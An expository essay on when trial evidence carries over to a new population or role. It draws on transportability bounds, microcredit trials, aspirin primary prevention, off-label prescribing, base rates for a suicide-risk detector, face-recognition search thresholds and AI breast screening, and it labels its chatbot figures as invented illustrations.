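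Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, deliberately created a failure of overlap to check the remedies. They took a trial that compared two text messages, one offering a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections and one inviting people to a walk-in clinic, and removed the women from the data. Among the remaining men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of those invited to the clinic. The researchers then tried to predict the effect at a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women.

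Analysts commonly handle such a gap by estimating the effect for men only, or by leaving gender out of the adjustment. Both methods overestimated the effect for the whole clinic because the kits had worked better for men. Without any assumptions about women, the bounds would run from roughly -0.43 to 0.71 (ignoring differences in age), which would not help the clinic choose between the messages.

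Zivich and colleagues recommend filling the gap with a model built on outside evidence about the missing group. Their model came close to the full trial's result, though with less precision, when they gave it accurate information about women, but it overestimated the effect when the information was inaccurate. The accurate information came from the data they had removed, so the test shows that the method works with good information, which a real clinic would have to find elsewhere.

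### Measured differences explain only part of the gap

Even with full overlap, adjusting for the characteristics researchers recorded often doesn't work well. In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate differences in effects due to who took part from those due to the site, and applied it to trials of welfare-to-work programmes. According to Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, Lu and colleagues found that differences in participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

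Jin and colleagues tested the adjustment on a much larger collection, 680 studies at 65 sites from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. They predicted each site's result from another site's, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The adjusted estimates weren't reliably closer to the true results. The method also understated the remaining uncertainty, so its 95% prediction intervals contained the result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment.

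But the same study also found that, on a standardised scale, the shift that the recorded characteristics could not explain was usually smaller than the shift in those characteristics. Researchers could therefore use the observed shift to set an allowance for the unexplained one. Intervals built this way had about the right coverage and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

However, the laboratories in these projects were all trying to run the same study, and their samples differed for many small, accidental reasons. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when the recruitment strategy changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. A change of role often changes the user group by design, as when a chatbot moves from a prevention course to a crisis line, so there is little reason to expect the unseen differences to be smaller than the visible ones.

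Another approach is to directly choose a limit on how far outcomes may differ between trial participants and similar people in the new population. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, sets this limit with a single number, Λ. An analyst can raise Λ step by step and report the value at which the benefit is no longer certain. The method can't establish which value of Λ is realistic.

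### Why settings are harder than people

A trial with a thousand participants can compare many people, but it often covers only one setting. The hospital would not have learned anything about unchecked drafts by enrolling more participants. Evidence about settings comes from comparing sites, and there are rarely many sites to compare.

Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, illustrate the problem with two sites and two features of the setting. To make their example concrete, let the features be a nurse's time per patient, c₁, and follow-up time per patient, c₂, both in hours. Assume that each hour changes the effect of an AI system by a constant amount:

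$$\text{effect} = \tau_0 + c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2.$$

Here τ₀ is the effect with neither kind of support, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the changes in that effect for each hour of nursing and of follow-up. One site provides neither, so its trial measures τ₀. The other provides an hour of each, and its effect is 1.2 units larger, so θ₁ + θ₂ = 1.2. The two trials don't determine θ₁ and θ₂ separately.

At a new site with two hours each of nursing and follow-up, the effect must be τ₀ + 2.4, because doubling both features doubles their joint contribution. At a site with one hour of nursing and no follow-up, the effect is τ₀ + θ₁, and θ₁ could be any number. Nursing might contribute all 1.2 units, or none, or 5 while follow-up takes away 3.8. All of these fit both trials perfectly. If we also assume that neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 unit per hour, θ₁ must lie between 0.2 and 1.

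If effects add up in a straight line, which two sites can't test, the trials determine the effect at the site with two hours of each, even though that site is outside the studied range. The effect at the site with nursing alone remains unknown, although each feature is within the studied range, because the two features always changed together in the trials. Recruiting the same kinds of patients at that site wouldn't resolve this.

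Boyarsky and colleagues then applied their method to trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in seven countries. They left out one country's results at a time and tried to predict the loans' effect on household revenue there using the other six. Six sites allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model of the lending environment had nine terms, built from the interest rate, the loan size and the way lenders promoted the loans. The data therefore could not determine at least four combinations of these terms, however many households each trial included.

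To get usable bounds, they added three assumptions one at a time. They capped every term's influence, then assumed that higher interest rates don't increase the benefit, and finally assumed that no interaction or squared term matters more than any single feature does on its own. They report results for two countries whose true effects were almost the same, 79.8 revenue units in Bosnia and 80.9 in Morocco.

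Under all three assumptions, the bounds for Bosnia were entirely positive, from 37.1 to 127.3, and contained the true estimate. The same assumptions gave bounds from -1,653.1 to 4,763.4 for Morocco, whose lending environment differed more from those of the other countries.

Even the Bosnian result is fragile. Without the third assumption, the bounds were nearly 4,400 units wide and included zero. Weakening that assumption, so that it compares each interaction only with the features that make it up, also left the direction of the effect unsettled, as did removing any one of the six countries. With sampling error included, the range was -1,069.6 to 1,407.0. In four of seven ways of splitting the data, no solution satisfied all the assumptions. The encouraging result for Bosnia therefore depends at least as much on an assumption about interactions as on the six trials.

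Organisations that deploy AI often have less evidence than this. If a system has been tested at only one site, with one set of safeguards, they have no results from other settings to compare.

### What each assumption contributes

Defenders of reuse can reply that extrapolation is always possible under some assumption, and that refusing to make such an assumption is no more scientific than making one. Pearl and Bareinboim have some sympathy for this view. They complain that researchers list "threats" to external validity because it looks prudent, but seldom state "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which a result would carry over. Researchers who assume, for example, that certain characteristics don't interact can carry over more results than the general theory allows. Zivich and colleagues add that a clinic must decide what to offer women whether or not the trial included them.

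The reply is correct, but it applies equally to assumptions nobody should accept. Bounds help because they show how much of a conclusion depends on each assumption. The table shows this for the crisis line, where 60% of users have severe symptoms.

| What the organisation assumes about people with severe symptoms | Their benefit, e | Average benefit for all users |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -1 to 1 | -0.50 to 0.70 |
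| 40% recover with the existing service, as its records show | -0.40 to 0.60 | -0.14 to 0.46 |
| The records are right, and the chatbot is no worse for them than the existing service | 0 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
| Their benefit lies between those for mild and moderate symptoms | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| They benefit as much as the other users do on average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An organisation that reports only the last row can make a benefit of 0.25 look as well supported as a trial result. The table shows that the benefit is certain only if the organisation assumes the chatbot is no worse than the existing service for people with severe symptoms. Critics of the move would dispute that assumption, and the trial contains no evidence about it.

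Boyarsky and colleagues recommend choosing the assumptions before running the analysis, adding them one at a time, and reporting the specifications that fail as well as those that succeed. Otherwise an analyst could keep trying assumptions until one produced the desired answer.

It also helps to work out how low e would have to be to reverse the conclusion. On the crisis line, the average benefit disappears if e falls to about -0.17, or 17 fewer recoveries for every 100 people with severe symptoms. Clinicians may be able to judge whether that is plausible, even if they can't estimate e itself. But a positive average isn't enough to justify the move. If e were -0.10, the average would still be 0.04, even though the chatbot would be reducing recovery among people with severe symptoms, who make up most of its users.

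## How medicine decides whether trial evidence covers a new use

The organisation with the crisis line had to guess how people with severe symptoms would respond, because its trial had excluded them. Doctors routinely make such guesses, since many of their patients would not have qualified for the trials behind their treatment. In *External validity of randomised controlled trials* (2005), the neurologist Peter Rothwell lists 39 features of a trial that can stop its result from applying elsewhere, from the choice of hospitals to how closely the staff watched for side effects.

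Surgeons' skill is one factor that affects whether a trial's result applies elsewhere. One trial tested surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery in people without symptoms. It accepted only surgeons with good safety records, turning away 40% of applicants at first, and later barred surgeons whose patients did badly. The operation lowered the five-year risk of stroke by about 5 percentage points. In the trial, 1.5% of patients had a stroke or died around the time of surgery, but the figure was 4.3% in comparable published series from other hospitals. If nothing else differed, the extra 2.8 points would cancel more than half the benefit.

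Timing can matter as much. A European trial tested the same operation in people who had recently had symptoms. British patients typically waited more than two months to enter the trial, while Belgian and Dutch patients waited three weeks. Among people with severe narrowing, surgery lowered the five-year risk of a stroke on the affected side by about 20 percentage points at centres with short delays and by about 8 at centres with longer delays. None of the trial's publications mentioned the difference in delays.

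Rothwell's most worrying example compares two trials of warfarin, which prevents clots, in people who had already had a stroke or a warning of one. Patients in one trial had an irregular heartbeat and patients in the other did not. After adjustment for other differences, bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in the group with a regular heartbeat, though few people would expect this difference in heartbeat to affect the drug's safety. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 250), but even the low end of the interval is more than a doubling.

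### Aspirin before and after a first heart attack

Low-dose aspirin makes platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, less likely to clump. Doctors give it to people who have survived a heart attack or stroke, a use called secondary prevention. Primary prevention means giving the same pill to people who have had neither. The drug's role is different there because these people are healthier and have less to gain.

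*Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease* (Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration, 2009) pooled 22 trials of both kinds. Among people who already had vascular disease, aspirin lowered the yearly rate of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths from 8.2% to 6.7%, or 15 fewer events per 1,000 people. Among people without previous disease, it lowered the rate from 0.57% to 0.51%, or 0.6 fewer per 1,000, but raised their yearly rate of major bleeds outside the brain from 0.07% to 0.10%. The collaboration judged aspirin's net value in primary prevention uncertain.

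By then, many healthy people were taking aspirin. Regulators in more than 35 countries had approved it for primary prevention, according to *Aspirin as Primary Prevention of Acute Coronary Heart Disease Events*. This use was based on more than evidence from secondary prevention, since some early trials in healthy people had encouraging results. A trial among American physicians, for example, reported 44% fewer heart attacks, though no difference in cardiovascular deaths. *Contemporary use of coronary artery calcium for the allocation of aspirin* points out that those trials took place before other preventive treatments were widespread.

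Three large trials published in 2018 tested the newer role again. ARRIVE enrolled people without diabetes whom its investigators considered at moderate risk. ASCEND (Bowman, Mafham et al., *Effects of Aspirin for Primary Prevention in Persons with Diabetes Mellitus*) enrolled adults with diabetes but no evident cardiovascular disease. ASPREE (McNeil et al., 2018) enrolled healthy people in Australia and the United States, nearly all aged 70 or over.

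| Trial | Participants | Cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year | Rate relative to placebo (95% interval) | Bleeds per 1,000 people per year | Rate relative to placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARRIVE | 12,546 | 0.4 fewer | 0.96 (0.81 to 1.13) | 1.0 more | 2.11 (1.36 to 3.28) |
| ASCEND | 15,480 | 1.5 fewer | 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) | 1.2 more | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.52) |
| ASPREE | 19,114 | 0.6 fewer | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.08) | 2.4 more | 1.38 (1.18 to 1.62) |

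The yearly figures are approximate, and the trials counted different things. For example, ARRIVE's bleeds are gastrointestinal and mostly mild, while the other two trials counted major bleeds.

Only ASCEND found a statistically clear benefit. Over an average of 7.4 years, 8.5% of the aspirin group had a serious vascular event, compared with 9.6% of the placebo group. But 4.1% of the aspirin group had a major bleed, compared with 3.2% of the placebo group. For every 1,000 people who took aspirin, about 11 fewer had a serious vascular event and about 9 more had a major bleed. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the bleeding "largely counterbalanced" the benefit.

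ASPREE also found more deaths from all causes with aspirin, which nobody could have predicted from the older evidence. The rate was 12.7 per 1,000 people per year, against 11.1 without it, and *Aspirin for Primary Stroke Prevention* attributes most of the excess to cancer. The excess may be due to chance. ASCEND found almost the same number of cancers in its two groups, although it counted new cases rather than deaths.

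In a second analysis of ARRIVE, limited to participants who followed the trial's instructions, the aspirin group had about half as many heart attacks. *Aspirin in the Modern Era of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* rightly calls this analysis less causally valid, because people who keep taking a pill for years differ from people who stop. Rothwell shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Among patients assigned to surgery in the European artery trial, those who had the operation had less than half the odds of stroke or death of those who did not. Yet the randomised comparison found no overall benefit from surgery. Surgeons and anaesthetists had judged some patients too frail to operate on, and nothing in those patients' recorded characteristics revealed their frailty.

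### Why the benefit shrinks faster than the harm

We can write the benefit and the harm of aspirin, in events per 1,000 people per year, as

$$\text{benefit} = v\,(1 - RR_v), \qquad \text{harm} = b\,(RR_b - 1).$$

Here v and b are the rates of vascular events and major bleeding without aspirin. RR_v and RR_b are the relative rates, each the rate with aspirin divided by the rate without. In the pooled trials of people with vascular disease, v was 82 and aspirin prevented about 18% of events, which gives the benefit of 15. In the trials of people without vascular disease, v was only 5.7, so the benefit would have fallen to about 1 even if aspirin had prevented the same share of events.

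The harm depends on b, which doesn't fall in proportion to v. Older people bleed more, so b was 6.2 in ASPREE, where a relative rate of 1.38 meant 2.4 extra bleeds. Selecting healthy people with a high risk of heart disease doesn't help much, because the 2009 analysis found that the main risk factors for heart disease also raise the risk of bleeding. *A Study of Cardiovascular Events iN Diabetes*, which describes *ASCEND*'s design, warned of this problem. People with diabetes have two to three times the usual risk of vascular events and so more to gain from aspirin, but they also bleed more.

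A wrong guess about v can reverse the decision. When McNeil and colleagues planned ASPREE, they expected 22.4 cardiovascular events per 1,000 people per year. If aspirin prevents 12% of them, the figure from the 2009 analysis, it would prevent 2.7 events, slightly more than the 2.4 major bleeds it causes. The actual rate was 11.3, so aspirin would prevent only 1.4 events. If a major bleed is as bad as a cardiovascular event, the break-even rate is 20 events per 1,000 people per year.

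McNeil and colleagues attribute the low rate to their participants' good health and to a long decline in cardiovascular disease in both countries. ARRIVE also had fewer events than expected. Its principal investigator, Michael Gaziano, suggested in CME30's *Jury still out on aspirin a day to prevent heart attack* (2018) that drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol may have protected some participants. Most people in ASCEND were also taking such drugs. The comparator had changed from little preventive treatment in the early trials to good preventive treatment, which reduced the benefit aspirin could add. Evidence can therefore go out of date even when the product and its users stay the same.

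The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Suppose, using invented figures, that it halves the number of new cases but gives harmful dieting advice to 1 user in 100. Among women at high risk, 20 in 100 of whom would otherwise become ill, it prevents 10 cases for each user it misadvises. If a university offers it to all students, 2 in 100 of whom would otherwise become ill, it prevents one case for each user it misadvises. The chatbot halves the risk in both groups, but the case for offering it to all students is much weaker.

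### Prescribing beyond the approved use

Doctors can also change a drug's role one patient at a time by prescribing it off-label, which means for a purpose or a kind of patient that its approval doesn't cover. This is legal in the United States, and *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* classed 25% of Americans' prescription uses as off-label. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* cites an estimate of 21% of prescriptions, and says that 73% of those lacked scientific evidence for the use. At those rates, about 15% of all prescriptions would be off-label and lack scientific evidence for the use.

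It is hard to establish how much harm this does. The American survey found worse health among people who used drugs off-label, but people may be more likely to try off-label drugs when they are very ill or approved drugs haven't worked. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* describes a review that found no good-quality evidence on whether off-label prescribing to children causes more adverse reactions, although earlier studies suggested a link.

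Doctors can't easily find out from their own practice either. One doctor may see too few cases to tell a drug's effect from a placebo effect, or from improvement many patients would have had anyway. A good outcome can therefore encourage a doctor to prescribe the drug off-label again without showing that the drug worked. *On-Label or Off-Label* adds that few systems collect data on how well drugs work in these uses, though ordinary safety monitoring records adverse reactions.

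Rules about evidence may reduce poorly supported off-label prescribing. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* describes an obstetrics department that reviewed its prescriptions from before and after the law took effect. The proportion of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% for inpatients and from 8.3% to 2.5% for outpatients. The review covered only one department and had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the law.

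### Transfers that regulators accept

Regulators let some evidence carry over to a new use without a full new trial. They do this for biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs such as antibodies. The maker first shows in the laboratory that the copy closely matches the original, and then usually compares the two in patients with one disease. Regulators may then approve the copy for the original's other diseases. The maker must justify each one by showing that the drug works in a similar way there and that there is no reason to expect the body to handle it differently or react against it more.

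European and Canadian regulators disagreed about the first biosimilar, or close copy, of infliximab, an anti-inflammatory antibody. The copy's makers had tested it in two diseases of the joints and spine. European regulators also approved it for inflammatory bowel disease, but Canada's regulator at first refused because small differences seen in laboratory tests between the copy and the original might matter in the bowel. Canada later allowed the use, and a randomised trial in Crohn's disease, a form of inflammatory bowel disease, then found that the copy worked about as well as the original.

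That success supports a narrow kind of reuse. Earlier trials had already shown that the original infliximab helps people with Crohn's disease, so the only open question was whether the copy behaves like the original. This is closer to updating a model that stays in the same role than to giving a model a new role.

Applying evidence from adults to children is a change of users. Regulators may accept adult trials as evidence that a drug works in children if the disease and the response to treatment are similar enough in both groups. Much of the evidence on dosing and safety still has to be new, because the maker must find a dose that produces drug levels in children's blood comparable to those in adults, and must collect safety data from children.

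### Whether a result applies by default

For most medical decisions, which don't go through this kind of regulatory review, doctors and guideline writers tend to assume that a trial's relative effect holds for their patients unless they see a compelling reason to doubt it. Fuller and Flores (2015), in *The Risk GP Model*, trace this rule through medical textbooks and guidelines. They cite a systematic review by Post, de Beer and Guyatt, who recommend applying the trial's relative effect to the patient's own risk without treatment. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, a 25% risk would fall to 20%, and a 5% risk to 4%.

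The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects this default. In her view, as *Randomised trials in context* explains it, a successful trial shows that the treatment helped some of the people in it, but the claim that it will help people elsewhere needs further evidence. She says an effect would carry over if the same causal laws governed the outcome in both populations and both contained the same mix of causally similar people. The transport formula relaxes the second condition by reweighting, but only if the analyst knows which characteristics matter. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, thinks that carrying over an exact effect may require the populations to be alike in every relevant respect. Both philosophers expect such close similarity to be rare.

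Fuller and Flores mostly side with the critics. They argue that the default rule depends entirely on the trial representing the new patients, an assumption doctors seldom check. Post and colleagues offer a list of questions, such as whether biological differences might weaken the response, but Fuller and Flores object that the list doesn't explain how to answer them.

Even if we carry over a relative effect instead of a difference in percentage points, the prediction depends on which relative effect we use. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10%. It halves the risk of having one and multiplies the chance of avoiding one by 1.125 (from 80% to 90%). For a patient whose risk is 50%, the first ratio gives a risk of 25% and the second about 44%. For a patient whose risk is 5%, the second gives a 107% chance of avoiding a heart attack, which is impossible. We can't tell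 from the trial alone which ratio, if either, stays constant across patients.

Knowledge of how a treatment works could supply the positive grounds that Cartwright wants, but Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that researchers often understand mechanisms only partly, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Rothwell gives the example of drugs that suppress abnormal heart rhythms after a heart attack. These rhythms are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The drugs did reduce the abnormalities, but in a large trial they increased deaths.

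Steel's work also deals with a circularity, which Trott discusses in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, and we want to know whether they also do so in humans. To be sure that rats and humans respond alike, we might have to study humans so thoroughly that we no longer needed the rats. Any demand for positive grounds has to require less study of the new case than this, or nobody could ever reuse evidence.

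Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects to how both sides frame the problem. He thinks that asking how far a study's result extends encourages poor reasoning, and proposes reasoning about the target instead. For aspirin, that would mean asking what all the evidence implies about a healthy 75-year-old. An old trial would be only one part of that evidence, alongside current rates of heart disease and bleeding.

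### Both positions applied to aspirin

The default rule worked fairly well for aspirin's benefit. The 2009 analysis found a 12% reduction in people without previous disease, and ASCEND later found the same reduction in people with diabetes, who had made up only about 4% of the participants in the 2009 analysis. ARRIVE and ASPREE had less favourable results, but their confidence intervals include a 12% reduction. *Antithrombotic Therapy in Primary and Secondary Prevention of Coronary Artery Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 13 primary-prevention trials that found an 11% reduction.

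But a correct relative effect was not enough to justify taking aspirin. In that pooled analysis, 241 people had to take it for one of them to avoid an event. A doctor who remembered only that aspirin prevents heart attacks would have missed that the margin between benefit and harm was small. Seeing this required applying the full rule, with an up-to-date estimate of the patient's risk and the same calculation for bleeding.

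Cartwright's approach leads to a more cautious answer. A shared mechanism was easy to argue for, since clots cause heart attacks in healthy people too, and aspirin's effect on platelets explains both the protection and the bleeding. The mechanism supports the direction of both effects, but it can't show which is larger when they differ by about one event per 1,000 people per year. Someone who insisted on positive grounds for extending the earlier results would therefore have asked for new trials. The three trials of 2018 needed more than 47,000 participants and years of follow-up. They were worth running because many millions of relatively healthy older people were taking aspirin, as McNeil and colleagues report.

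The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on how wrong the old result could be without changing the decision. If aspirin's benefit for heart-attack survivors were half the trial figure, aspirin would still prevent 7 or 8 events per 1,000 people per year. The default rule is reasonable when the margin for error is that wide. For a healthy 75-year-old, a small error in any of the four numbers in the formulas can reverse the decision, and the default rule doesn't protect against that.

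Too much caution about applying trial results also harms people. Every trial of warfarin in patients with an irregular heartbeat found a benefit, but complications were much rarer in the trials than in routine practice, so doctors doubted that the results applied to their patients. Rothwell partly blames these doubts for major under-prescribing, particularly to people over 75. This age group made up more than 70% of patients with the condition and was the most likely to have a stroke without treatment.

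## Why the same accuracy gives different errors in a new role

Aspirin does less good in healthy people mainly because they have fewer heart attacks and strokes to prevent. Similar arithmetic applies to AI detectors, such as a chatbot component that flags users who may be suicidal. Even if the detector is just as accurate in its new role, the numbers of false alarms and missed cases depend on how many of the new users are at risk.

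### One detector in two roles

Two numbers usually describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector of suicide risk has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. An organisation first uses it in a prevention app, where 0.5% of users are at risk, and then on a crisis line, where 30% are. These shares are the base rates. (The figures are invented.) For 10,000 people in each role, the results are:

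| | Prevention app | Crisis line |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 50 | 3,000 |
| Correct alerts | 45 | 2,700 |
| People at risk whom the detector misses | 5 | 300 |
| False alerts | about 498 | 350 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 89% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 23 |

In the app, 11 of every 12 alerts are false, and staff may start to ignore them. On the crisis line, most alerts are correct, but an all-clear is much less reliable than in the app. Staff who learned from the app that they could safely leave unflagged users alone would overlook 300 people at risk.

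The overall share of correct answers doesn't reflect any of this, because it is similar in both roles, at 95.0% in the app and 93.5% on the crisis line. In the app, a detector that never raised an alert would be correct 99.5% of the time.

We can get the same result from odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

$$\text{odds after an alert} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{specificity}}.$$

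The fraction is the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. An alert multiplies the odds by 18 in both roles, but the odds start at about 1 to 199 in the app and 3 to 7 on the crisis line.

### When sensitivity and specificity change too

So far we have assumed that the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges that they can vary. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they often vary between groups, which is known as the spectrum effect. Most conditions are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the cut-off. A hospital clinic sees many severe cases, which are easy to detect, but its patients without the condition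 often have something similar. In the general population, cases tend to be milder and most people without the condition are clearly healthy. A test that moves from the hospital to the general population will therefore typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity.

A test's accuracy can differ greatly between groups of patients. In one study that Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, an exercise test for coronary artery disease had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but only 3.8 in people with higher pressure. For someone with a 30% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise that chance to 88% in the first group and 62% in the second. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) found that the accuracy of cervical smear tests in 1,781 women varied with age,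 the study setting and the result of a test for human papillomavirus.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between accuracy and base rate. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in the base rate. In our example, the base rate rises by 29.5 points. If the detector followed the same pattern, its specificity on the crisis line would be between 80% and 92%, and it would raise roughly 560 to 1,400 false alerts instead of 350.

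Those figures come from medical tests, so they are only a rough guide to a chatbot. But the same mechanism is plausible here, because many people who contact a crisis line without being suicidal are still desperate and may use similar words. Sensitivity could rise if people at risk speak more openly on a crisis line, or fall if they write in ways the detector's developers never saw.

How researchers choose test cases can produce the same effect. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a study compares patients who have bacterial infections with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the test gets 97% of each group right. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with cold-like symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time based on the study's figures, but 50% based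 on the general-population figures. A benchmark that contrasts explicit suicide threats with small talk would overstate a detector's accuracy in the same way.

### Where to set the alert threshold

An organisation must also decide how likely a risk has to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a person is at risk, c_FN the cost of failing to act for someone who is (a false negative), and c_FP the cost of acting for someone who is not (a false positive). Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Acting is better when

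$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}.$$

Errors can cause distress and loss of trust as well as financial loss. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the organisation should act whenever the risk exceeds 1%. If a miss is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%. The threshold therefore depends on what an alert triggers. Showing someone a helpline number does little harm if the alert is wrong, but sending police to their home can do a lot.

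The formula depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alert, so nobody has to put a price on a missed suicide. Any organisation that sets a threshold has implicitly chosen this ratio. A threshold of 5% implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alert. A harder problem is that the formula treats each case as independent. If counsellors are busy, a false alert also delays help for someone else, so c_FP rises with the number of alerts.

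The formula also shows that a detector can improve a decision only when the risk threshold for acting lies between the risk after an all-clear and the risk after an alert. In the app, those risks are 0.05% and 8.3%, so if an action is worthwhile only above 10%, staff shouldn't take it even for users with an alert. On the crisis line, the risk is 4.3% even after an all-clear, so if an action is worthwhile above 2%, as asking directly about suicide may well be, counsellors should take it with everyone. The ranges for the two roles overlap only between 4.3% and 8.3%.

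Many detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off for an alert. Suppose the app's cut-off is 60, and a score of 60 there corresponds to a 5% risk. On the crisis line, the odds that a person is at risk, before considering the score, are about 85 times as high as in the app. If a score of 60 is equally strong evidence in both places, it corresponds to a risk of about 82% on the crisis line. An organisation that kept the old cut-off would get no alert for people whose risk was just below 82%.

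The same issue arises with tests for tuberculosis, which is common in some countries and rare in others. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* recommends that testing policies address each setting separately, because even when a test's accuracy stays the same, the number of cases it misses and the number of healthy people treated depend on the base rate.

### Confirming one face and searching millions

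At a passport gate, face recognition software compares a traveller with one photograph, which is called one-to-one matching. When police have a picture of an unknown person, the software can compare it with everyone in a database, or gallery. This is one-to-many matching. The algorithm may be the same, but a search gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. Suppose it is one in a million. At the gate, an impostor with someone else's passport has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. In a search of 10 million faces, the expected number of false matches is

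$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10.$$

Even if the right person is in the gallery and the software finds them, they will appear among about ten strangers. These averages also don't show differences between groups of people. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that performance still differs between demographic groups in the latest one-to-one tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

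One in a million is also NIST's default false match rate for one-to-one tests. At that rate, an algorithm a little better than the middle of the field failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs that showed the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

For searches, NIST reports how often the software returns a false match when the person is not in the gallery. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC that missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a setting where 1 in 1,000 such searches produced a false match. To keep to that 1 in 1,000 rate with a gallery of 10 million faces, software that made each comparison independently would need a false match rate of about one in ten billion per comparison, 10,000 times lower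 than the one-to-one default. Searches can therefore be accurate, but they need a much stricter threshold than one chosen for a passport gate.

The technology has continued to improve. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says that NIST's largest test now uses a gallery of 12 million people, and that the company's errors in searches of visa and border photographs have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

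NIST uses one-to-one results to decide which developers can enter its one-to-many test. It already had such a rule in 2019, and *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports a new minimum standard from October 2026. Developers who meet it still have to take the one-to-many test.

Searches have two roles, which NIST (2019) calls identification and investigation. In identification, the software returns only matches above a threshold, which suits decisions that are mostly automated, such as access to a building. In investigation, the software applies no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, so if the person is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* explains that a human expert must review all the candidates.

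NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, face searches often ranked the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. An officer who treats the top candidate as a confirmed identity is using an investigative lead as an identification, and wrongful arrests have followed face searches.

### Replacement, triage and add-on

The consequences of a test's errors also depend on what happens before and after it. The epidemiologist Patrick Bossuyt and his colleagues distinguish three roles for a new test. It can replace an existing test, serve as triage to determine who gets the existing test, or be an add-on after it.

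When a new test replaces an old one, both its misses and its false alarms carry through to the result. In triage, its misses matter most, because the people it rules out get no further check, while the next test can correct its false alarms. As an add-on, it can find cases that earlier tests missed, but it may also add false alarms. The same accuracy can therefore be good enough for one role and too low for another.

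AI in breast screening shows the difference. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting may settle the result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two ways of adding AI. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD added AI to the two radiologists, who read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination with a high enough AI score also went to the consensus meeting. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, also in Sweden, used AI for triage. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

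An add-on third reader faces a lower base rate of cancer than the readers before it. In German data, screening detects about 70% of cancers. If that is 5 detected cancers per 1,000 women, about 2 per 1,000 remain for the third reader to find, among nearly 1,000 women without cancer.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's first analysis, which covered 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

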